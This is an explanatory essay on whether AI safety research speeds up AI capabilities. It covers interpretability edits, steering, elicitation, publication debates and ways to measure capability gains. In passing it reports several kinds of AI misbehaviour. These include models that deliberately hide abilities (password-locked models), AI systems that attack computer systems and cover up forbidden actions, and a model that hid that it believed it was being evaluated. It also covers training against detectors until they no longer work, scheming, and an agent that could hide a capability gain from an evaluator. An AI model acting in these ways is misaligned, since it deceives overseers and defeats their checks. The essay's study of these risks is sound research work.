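Pruning is more speculative. Networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition. This creates connections between unrelated concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies such connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. If researchers could identify these accurately, they might be able to remove them and recover a sparse model with only the useful connections.

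Turner and colleagues, working with a single-layer transformer, want to remove interference in the connections so that people can read the network like a computer program. This might improve the model slightly, but it may not make it faster. The connections are "virtual weights", which researchers calculate by expanding the network into a larger set of interpretable parts, and a model that is sparse in this expanded form could still be larger and slower than the original. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that a breakthrough on superposition could cut the compute that transformers need by a factor of ten, but this was an illustration, not an estimate from data.

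An AI agent has already inspected a network and edited its weights directly, though not as part of a safety project. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without conventional training. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 130,000. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

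Most of that gain came from fixing a fault. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model repeated itself until it hit the length limit on 93% of the problems, and the edit reduced this to 33.1%. The unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its "thinking" mode off, which is the default setting. Astra's edits did little for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Even so, an agent that can find and fix faults this way might be useful to a developer with a faulty model.

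### Steering as a source of training data

In Anthropic's August study, agents brought an interpretability tool, activation steering, into a training pipeline. The simplest form of steering uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one inviting flattery and one inviting frankness. A researcher records the model's internal activity on each prompt as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other to get a direction. A program then adds some multiple of that direction to the model's activity as it writes, which makes its answers franker. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described a case in which the direction from a single pair of prompts worked where complex methods did not.

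Developers usually get non-sycophantic training examples by prompting for them. Anthropic reports that Claude got cleaner examples by steering the model instead. Steering may explain part of the winning method's lead over the more restricted runs, but the agents that found it also had more training methods to choose from.

Reducing flattery improved the model's behaviour, but nobody showed that it made the model more capable. The method would have passed even if it had increased capability, because Anthropic rejected only methods that damaged one of a limited set of abilities.

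The April agents also used internal signals, for instance to choose training data in Overlap Density. That method helped a model learn a task from bad labels, which is closer to a capability gain than reducing flattery.

When a developer uses an internal signal as a reward, the model learns to produce the signal itself. In comments that Hobbhahn and Chan collected for their post, Nanda expected interpretability-assisted training from human feedback to easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought it important to test. Nanda also warned that such training might break the interpretability techniques and make failures more subtle. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this kind of problem to leaking a test set, because a model trained against a detector may only have learned to get past it. The developer could then have a somewhat better model but a monitor that no longer works.

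In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* described talks between OpenAI and the interpretability start-up Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI could want that work for safety, better products or both, and its interest does not show how much the work improves a model.

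### Should interpretability research stay public?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability researchers might have to keep their work private as the field succeeds. He supports interpretability research and guessed at the time that it was not close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. But if researchers ever understood networks well enough to make a real difference to safety, he argued, they would first start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements", and they would need to make their work private before then. He wanted a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepted that secrecy would slow research, and thought it much more important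 for direct capabilities research to go private.

One commenter doubted that interpretability leads to capability gains, because most advances in modern machine learning, apart from scale, seemed to come from people tinkering with architectures and keeping what worked. The commenter knew of only two papers in which interpretability had helped language models, both from the same lab. But Oliver Habryka and others had pointed out in conversation that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas.

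Agents reduce the labour that tinkering takes, although every trial on a large model still uses computing power. They could also work through the interpretability literature and try the ideas in it, much as the August agents did with papers on alignment. If they do, a published finding is more likely to reach someone who can use it, whether or not tinkering remains the main source of progress.

Another commenter thought Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights, which researchers could keep secret without tremendous harm. If it is mainly a set of tools, secrecy does much more harm, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their own models.

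Hobbhahn and Chan share some of Soares's worry. They think the better interpretability gets, the more it will help both alignment and capabilities, so the small number of spillovers by 2023 might only mean the field was still too weak to be useful. They recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change how people build or train models, while probes carry less and one more example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. They suggest sharing riskier work with a small trusted group first.

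The people they consulted disagreed widely. Stephen Casper pointed out that most techniques for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their tasks. Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted a large, thriving field, but thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding. One commenter thought publishing was plainly good for relative progress, since far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which includes induction heads, but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful", and gave Hyena as an example of work it had inspired.

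H3 supports publishing interpretability findings more than Payor's comment suggests. Keeping induction heads secret might not have prevented H3, because Fu and colleagues took associative recall, a closely related test, from an earlier source, and linear attention and state space models were already public. In the hybrid models, the design they based on the tests improved perplexity by about 0.2 points. The induction heads paper also gave safety researchers one of their clearest examples of a mechanism inside a language model.

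None of this refutes Soares, who was arguing about a more successful field than the one that existed in 2023. H3 supports him on one point. It appeared within a year of the paper that inspired it, so a field that waits for signs of misuse before it closes would have little time to react. The case also suggests that Hobbhahn and Chan's advice is hard to follow, because somebody has to recognise a foundational insight before publishing it. One commenter on their post expected that people would often not know which kind of insight they had until years later.

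### Anthropic's move to practical tools

The field has since moved away from the ambition that worried Soares. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving concrete safety problems directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise.

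Lindsey gives two pressing reasons. First, models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can catch fewer problems by reading their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

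The new tools are quite general. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first turns some of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model uses in the middle of its reasoning. The lens needs only one linear calculation per layer, so it can directly replace an earlier version.

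One commenter on the H3 case study argued that exploratory research produces more that is useful for capabilities, because capability gains are easier to find than alignment gains. The commenter therefore thought researchers should aim their work at a specific safety problem. On that view, Anthropic's change of direction should produce fewer insights like those that led to H3. Another commenter objected that targeted research is less likely to help with problems nobody yet knows about.

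The tools themselves could help with capabilities research, because an engineer who wants to know why a model fails at algebra needs to see its intermediate steps just as much as an investigator who wants to know why it lied. Both research groups released their code and versions of the tools trained for open models, so other developers can start without Anthropic's resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents equipped with their tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They did not try it on a model that was merely bad at something, which would directly test whether the tool speeds up capabilities research.

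## Elicitation methods: getting more out of a model that already exists

Elicitation doesn't require understanding how a network works inside. A better prompt, a calculator or a few hundred training examples can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely shows. A finding of this kind may be only a sentence long, so it is easier to copy than a training program or a new architecture.

### Why safety researchers need elicitation

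Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If the model doesn't show an ability, it may lack it, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. In the second case, users who write better prompts will discover the ability after release. In PostTrainBench, adding a few worked examples to the prompt more than doubled the base models' average score.

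A model might also hold back on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues imitated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Testers can therefore rule out more hidden abilities by fine-tuning a model than by only prompting it.

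A related problem is that people who supervise a model that knows more than they do can't tell whether an answer is the best the model could give. Anthropic's April study, which used a weak teacher and a stronger student, partly examined this problem.

Product teams want good elicitation too, since customers pay for the best answer a model can give. But a tester who only needs to find out the best a model can do can let it try a problem a hundred times, while a product has to answer well on the first attempt and at a reasonable price. Product teams are therefore most likely to adopt the elicitation methods that are cheap and reliable.

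### From prompts to light training

Prompting is the cheapest method. A tester can reword the question, add worked examples or specify the format of the answer.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Without reasoning, it has to compute 17 × 24 = 408 in one step. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers it can read back.

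A scaffold is a program around the model that passes it information, runs its commands and returns the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software faults. The model fixed 2.7% when it was given files picked by a search program and had to write the fix in a single response. It fixed 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for language models.

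Scaffolding can also hinder a model, as the fixed sequence of steps did in the April study. This elicitation finding came from a safety project, but anyone who runs research agents can apply it.

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a model already knows without training it on correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the model labels a dataset itself. A program searches for a set of labels that has no contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct, and in which the model can predict each label from the others. The model then trains on those labels. On tests of truthfulness and of checking maths solutions, it did about as well as a model trained on correct labels. The researchers wanted a way to supervise models that know more than people do, but they also used the method to train a grader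 for a Claude chat assistant, which is close to product work.

Light fine-tuning changes the model itself, usually with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. It can produce very large gains, as it did for function calling in PostTrainBench. But training may also teach the model something new, in which case the result no longer shows what the model could do before.

### The case of "let's think step by step"

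People who worry about elicitation often cite a prompt from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022), which put the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of a model's answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt extracted the final answer. This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems.

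Four months earlier, Wei, Wang and colleagues had published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples with written reasoning in the prompt, and the GSM8K score of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models gained little or nothing.

Developers later trained models to reason this way instead of relying on prompts alone. The clearest example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek still prompted the model to reason before answering, but also used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers and the right format, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Its score on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Tillman (2026), writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, thinks long chains of thought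 trained this way have probably sped up AI progress in general. Newer work tries to do without written reasoning. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model learns a "continuous" chain of thought, made of numbers instead of text, without supervision of the intermediate steps.

The prompt's contribution to all this is harder to judge. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), by the AI company Conjecture, argued that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on language models, had known the trick for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, companies trained their models to use it. Conjecture concluded that the delay had "drastically slowed down progress". If that is right, publishing an elicitation trick could have serious consequences.

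One commenter replied that the trick became popular around the time of PaLM, when models became capable enough to benefit from it. The commenter argued that the delay made almost no difference to timelines, because anyone who wanted a model to do maths would have tried the trick, and people inside the AI labs had discussed it many times. The commenter also questioned whether training models to reason had produced a large gain, since ChatGPT, Codex and AlphaCode did not depend on it.

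DeepSeek's result shows that Conjecture was right on that last question. The publication dates support the commenter on the delay. Google researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" in November 2021, so three groups published versions of the idea within about seven months. Kojima and colleagues' sentence looks like a discovery that others would soon have made anyway, though the idea behind it was important.

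The case is also an imperfect precedent for spillover from safety research. None of the three papers came from a safety project, and Kojima and colleagues tested the same sentence on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and logic from the start, so this was not a narrow trick that unexpectedly turned out to be general. But the case does show that a method that seems only to bring out existing abilities can become the basis for a much stronger kind of training.

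### Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal

Some safety researchers want to make models better at safety research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, includes this in a plan for reaching "deference", the point at which AI systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly consider a developer who has to reach that point quickly.

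Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to a system only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job. A less capable system is easier to control and less likely to be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing aligned. But the system also needs skills that companies may neglect, such as research on messy conceptual questions, foresight about safety problems and good judgement where feedback is poor. If those skills arrive last, the developer has to keep building more capable and more dangerous models until they do. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to develop these skills earlier relative to other capabilities.

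They do not recommend making models generally more useful. They write that such work "would clearly accelerate AI progress" if it succeeded, and think it would rarely be a good use of a safety researcher's time, except perhaps very late. They would rather train a model in safety research environments or improve a narrow skill, such as mathematical proof, far beyond human level. They expect other skills to become the bottleneck soon after, but think the gain in speed could still matter.

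The plan is partly about elicitation, though Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that the boundaries of elicitation are unclear. A model that produces a poor philosophical argument may be failing to use an ability it has, or may lack the ability. They suggest testing models on questions where people know the right answer, to see whether a model uses all its knowledge, including specialised knowledge that its supervisors lack.

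### Can better philosophy stay out of AI research?

Later in 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong argued against proposals of this kind, using Greenblatt and Stastny's as its first example. Its author thinks many of the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety and capabilities research, including poor judgement, difficulty with messy concepts and unreliability where nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these would probably speed up AI research as well and leave less time for slower safety work. The author also doubts that ability is the main obstacle to handing over alignment research, since people would still need reasons to trust the model.

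According to the post, a skill such as philosophy is less useful for AI research than for alignment, but the benefit could spread in two ways. The model may improve at other things, as when training on logic puzzles raised scores on unrelated maths tests, or another developer may apply the method to a different skill. The post's main example of an elicitation method that looked harmless is "Let's think step by step". Secrecy may not help much, because even vague details can let someone reproduce a technique.

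The longest reply came from a researcher who works on making models better at philosophy and helped build a dataset on decision theory, the study of rational choice. The researcher agrees that new techniques spread by default, but points out that much of the useful work involves no new technique. People could record philosophers' discussions as training data or build tests for models to improve on. They could also do the gruntwork of writing good philosophy questions and grading instructions for an existing method in which one language model grades another's answers.

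According to the same reply, capabilities researchers often reject philosophy datasets as too far from what customers ask for. They say training on one kind of task typically doesn't generalise very far at smaller scales, though they consider longer reasoning something of an exception. The reply compares philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. Someone could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in English.

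The comparison works best if the model already has the general skill but fails to apply it in one setting. While working on the decision theory dataset, for example, the researcher's team saw older Claude models justify a choice with "because 0>1", although the researcher didn't remember them making such mistakes elsewhere. Training can correct that without improving the model's arithmetic in general. But if a model can't handle open-ended questions in any field, training that fixes the problem in philosophy could do more to help in other fields.

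Another commenter doubted that philosophical skill would help much with AI research, which seems to depend on narrower skills such as designing architectures and scaling up training. The post's author replied that general conceptual reasoning could help a model invent architectures and choose research directions, but conceded that a careful developer might be able to improve a model's strategic thinking without making it much better at AI research.

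Both sides expect a new technique to spread, and they disagree mainly about how far the effect of a dataset would spread. The distinction between techniques and datasets matters for automated safety research agents because most of those in Anthropic's August study returned training methods, which others can apply to new skills. In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, however, the agent could create only data. If the reply is right, that restriction reduced the risk of spillover, though nothing in Anthropic's paper indicates that the company imposed it for that reason.

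A narrow gain could still be dangerous. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 27 November 2026) argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current models safe. On this view, models are already somewhat misaligned, and better conceptual reasoning would help turn that misalignment into scheming. The post it responds to also describes scheming as a more serious downside than faster progress, but predicts that better conceptual reasoning will help safety more than it helps scheming.

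### An experiment on transfer

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about spread. Researchers would take a model, improve it at philosophy, and measure how much better it became at AI research, for example at training small models in PostTrainBench. A control model would get the same amount of training on unrelated text, so that the researchers didn't mistake the effect of extra training for transfer. They could then calculate

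$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on AI research tasks}}{\text{gain on philosophy tasks}}$$

with each gain expressed as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed, minus the control model's share.

This would test only whether the trained model improves at other things. To find out whether others could reuse the method, the researchers would also have to give it to a second team, without the philosophy data, and ask them to apply it to AI research. Suppose a dataset and a new training technique together close 50% of the gap in philosophy and 4% in AI research, for a transfer ratio of 0.08. The second team then uses the technique with its own data and closes 30% of the gap in AI research. An experiment that measured only the transfer ratio would have missed most of the spillover, because the technique helped with AI research far more than the first model's results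 showed.

The researchers should repeat the test on models of several sizes, because the claim that training generalises poorly is about smaller scales. They would also need a credible measure of philosophical skill, which is hard to find when experts disagree. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest asking models to reproduce unpublished conceptual research, which the models can't have seen in training. They also think a quick, imperfect test may be enough to show whether a method improves one skill more than another, as long as nobody optimises against it too hard.

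The closest existing evidence comes from other skills. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 logic puzzles and found that it also improved at competition maths. Logic puzzles are much closer to maths than philosophy is to AI research, so this result is weak evidence of how far the effects of a philosophy dataset would spread. In the study of password-locked models, fine-tuning on one locked task could unlock others, even when they had different passwords. Developers had deliberately hidden abilities that those models already had in full, which probably made it easier to release several at once. Both results are evidence against assuming that training on one skill will improve only that skill.

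## Measuring how much a single safety result advances capabilities

Transfer experiments take too long to run on every method an agent returns. Anthropic's August study used an inexpensive automated test to check every method's effect on general ability, but only to find methods that made the model worse. To measure gains, researchers can use a general capability score or estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. The importance of a gain also depends on how soon someone else would have found the method.

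### The capability check

Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects), GSM8K (the school maths problems mentioned earlier) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit). The evaluator calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score to account for chance variation from the limited number of questions. It disqualified a method if the trained model's interval on any of the three benchmarks fell entirely below the base model's. It did not flag improvements, so a method that raised all three scores by 20 points would have passed.

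The check had a real effect. On three of the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, no human idea both passed it and scored above zero on safety. But the rule is lenient. Suppose the base model gets 60% of a benchmark's 500 questions right, with a confidence interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. If the rule fails a trained model only when its interval falls entirely below the base model's, the trained model's score has to drop below about 51% to fail.

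A two-sided version would keep this rule, and the evaluator would also flag the method for review if the trained model's interval lies entirely above the base model's. In the same example, the trained model would have to score more than 68.4% to trigger a review, so a gain of eight points would still go unnoticed.

Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive because both answer the same questions, so it matters much less whether the test happened to be easy or hard. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference in their scores is about 2.8 points, and the evaluator could flag a gain of three points.

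The question-by-question test is more sensitive, but it also produces more false alarms. With 1,601 methods and three benchmarks, there are 4,803 comparisons. If no method had any real effect, about 120 of them would show a gain by chance under this test, compared with about 13 under the rule that the intervals must not overlap. Retesting the flagged models on new questions would reduce the 120 to about three.

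A method that isn't flagged may still have raised capability a little. To call it neutral, a developer would have to choose the largest change that doesn't matter, say two points either way, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that range. With 500 questions, the margin of error is 2.8 points, so the interval is too wide to fit. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to 1.4 points, and a method could qualify if the measured difference was under 0.6 points in either direction.

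In the August study, the evaluator sent the agent a pass or fail verdict along with the safety score. If the evaluator also failed methods for capability gains, an agent could get a method accepted by making the model slightly worse at arithmetic, which would hide the gain without removing it. Flagging the method to a person without telling the agent avoids this.

### What three benchmarks miss

None of the three benchmarks tests programming, long tasks on a computer or AI research, the skills a capabilities team would care about most. They are also too easy for frontier models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The small models in the August study had room to improve, but a large gain in a frontier model's capabilities might raise its scores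 by only a point or two.

Testing a trained model may not reveal efficiency gains. If a new method reaches the same scores with half the compute, the resulting model looks exactly like one trained the old way. To detect the gain, the evaluator would have to record the compute each method used and compare methods at equal scores. The August study gave every method the same budget, which makes it easy to see which method achieved more but hard to tell whether any could have achieved the same result with less.

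A more basic problem with both this check and the transfer ratio is that they measure a model, while spillover often comes from reusing the method. For instance, EM Posterior might leave general knowledge unchanged when it corrects labels about flattery and still be valuable for maths. Testing that means running it on maths, which takes more work than three quick benchmarks. It is also the capabilities experiment that a cautious developer may have wanted to avoid, and a positive result would give the developer a second finding to protect.

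### One capability score from many benchmarks

Adding benchmarks creates a different problem, because a method will usually raise some scores and lower others. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and used it to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability.

They began with a table of dozens of models and their scores on standard capability benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others, so a single sum captures most of the differences, and each model's value on it is its capability score. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order:

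$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in the same order as the capability score, except that it swaps the second and third. Those two models are each off by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. A developer can improve on such a benchmark just by building a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend defining safety research by goals that researchers can show, with data, to be separate from general capability. Their correlations come from 2024 models and may not hold for today's.

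More recent capability scores include the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) explains the statistics behind this kind of scale. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, and an old benchmark that every model passes doesn't limit how high the scale can go.

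The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability is calculated across many models, so it cannot measure how one method changed one model. A method could raise the score on a highly correlated benchmark without making the model any more capable, for instance by teaching it to admit when it doesn't know. Conversely, a method for reducing flattery might rely on a general training technique that makes the model more capable overall, even if flattery has no correlation with capability.

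The correlation is still useful as a baseline. Suppose that across many models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points on a safety benchmark. A method that adds ten points of safety and one point of capability has then added eight more points of safety than expected from its capability gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both effects, which amounts to much the same comparison.

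The effect of one method would probably be too small to detect by comparing the model's scores on Epoch AI's scale before and after training. In the data for Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is 6.9 points wide, more than three times the difference between the early and released versions of Claude Opus 4.8.

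### Compute-equivalent gain

A three-point rise on a benchmark is hard to interpret because the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first. Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the extra training compute a developer would have needed to match it without the new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare techniques as different as prompting and tool use.

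Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company could calculate a year's efficiency gain this way. The same steps work for a single method:

1. Train several models of different sizes with the old method and plot performance against training compute. This is the scaling curve.
2. Train one model with the new method and measure its performance.
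3. Read off the old curve how much compute the old method would need to reach that performance.
4. Divide that amount by the compute the new method used.

In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The year's gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. If a model trained with an agent's method matched one trained the old way on 30% more compute, the method's gain would be 1.3.

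The size of the advance depends on what "performance" means. Many researchers use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as do the perplexity scores in the H3 comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

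Most results from Anthropic's agents are post-training methods, so a measure based on loss would show no effect. Their effect has to be measured on benchmarks, which makes the gain specific to the benchmark. Matching Claude Opus 4.6's gain in function calling in PostTrainBench might have taken an enormous amount of extra pretraining, but matching its gain in competition maths would have taken far less. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, but each on the tasks it suited, so these figures don't measure gains in general capability.

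### From compute to days

A developer can turn a compute-equivalent gain into time by asking how long the field usually takes to find that much efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to match last year's performance. Gains multiply, so the conversion uses logarithms:

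$$\text{days} = 365 \times \frac{\ln(\text{gain})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})}$$

A hypothetical gain of 1.3 is equivalent to about 53 days of ordinary algorithmic progress (365 × 0.262 / 1.792). The table gives the result for other gains and growth rates.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1.1-fold gain | 1.3-fold gain | 2-fold gain | 5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32 days | 87 days | 230 days | 535 days |
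| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 19 days | 53 days | 141 days | 328 days |
| 10-fold (a rumour that Davidson mentions) | 15 days | 42 days | 110 days | 255 days |
| 88-fold (the 6-fold rate, sped up 2.5 times) | 8 days | 21 days | 56 days | 131 days |

The last row allows for AI speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic with unusually deep access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

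Training compute also contributes to capability, and its growth has not sped up to match, so doubling the rate of capability progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If the earlier rate was sixfold a year, a 1.3-fold gain now equals only 18 to 27 days of progress at Anthropic. This is fewer days than before because each day brings more progress, not because the gain is smaller.

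Even the basic rate of six is hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which fits a high rate, but that rate could also be four or ten. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so an average over several years may be out of date. Anthropic has better data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

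A gain worth 53 days of algorithmic progress would bring a more powerful model forward by less than 53 days, because developers also add compute. If training compute triples each year while efficiency grows sixfold, the combined growth is 18-fold, and a 1.3-fold gain brings a given level of capability forward by 365 × ln 1.3 / ln 18, or about 33 days. Even this estimate assumes that the leading developer adopts the method immediately and that it works as well in combination with the developer's other methods.

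### Redundant discovery

All these figures compare a world that has the method with one where nobody ever finds it. Usually somebody else would have found it eventually, which limits the discovery's effect.

Suppose a safety agent finds the 1.3-fold gain today and a capabilities team would have found it three weeks later. Developers who use the method are ahead of where they would have been during those three weeks, but not afterward. A dangerous model that appears in that period could arrive up to three weeks early, but one that appears a year later arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway. However large the gain, it therefore can't make a model arrive earlier by more than the length of the head start.

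Some of the lead might last if better models speed up research in the meantime. If they made research 5% faster for those three weeks, the developer would keep a lead of about one day. The capabilities team would also be free to look for something else, which is worth more if good ideas are plentiful.

The researcher who defended philosophy datasets in the LessWrong exchange relies heavily on the argument that AI companies already put so much effort into general skills, including AI research itself, that outsiders can add very little. If a new general training technique works, other researchers or a future Claude model would probably discover it too. But if companies would soon have the technique anyway, finding it first also does little for safety, and the effort could have gone to other safety research. The researcher considers this wasted effort a much stronger objection to such work than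 the risk of spillover.

A commenter in another forum discussion made a rougher version of the argument, guessing that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The commenter thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and compute is limited.

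Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could act as an autonomous agent. A participant in another discussion said that an account of these tests may have inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue goals by itself. But others, such as the developers of LangChain, were already building similar software, so the participant thought the tests had probably sped up this work by no more than a few weeks. Like most claims that something would have been developed anyway, this estimate is a guess about motives and dates.

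Automated agents could provide better evidence of how soon others would make the same discovery. A developer could give fresh agents a capabilities goal, block their access to the original finding, and record how long they take to discover it. If seven out of ten find it within two days, other companies with similar agents will probably find it soon. The test would be weaker evidence about developers who use different models, since copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. It would also be capabilities research itself, so it makes most sense for findings that already look important.

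The August study gives some reason to expect a lot of redundancy, since most of its methods came from published papers. Faster research also shortens the time until another team finds the same trick, and Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

Whether a finding is redundant also depends on who learns of it. A technique already known inside the leading companies may be new to developers of open models, who could advance considerably if a safety project published it.

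### Abilities nobody else is pursuing

The LessWrong post against such work replies that the work's defenders seem to believe safety researchers can readily improve models' reasoning on messy questions because companies neglect it. They also seem to believe that any spillover to other abilities would be small because companies have already made the easy gains there. The post argues that it is hard to maintain both beliefs if the two kinds of ability overlap.

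The defender answers that philosophy and capabilities research overlap much less than the post assumes, because some philosophical skills don't help with maths and moral questions differ from questions about what will happen in an experiment. If so, a safety project can make progress on philosophy without finding anything that a capabilities team wants.

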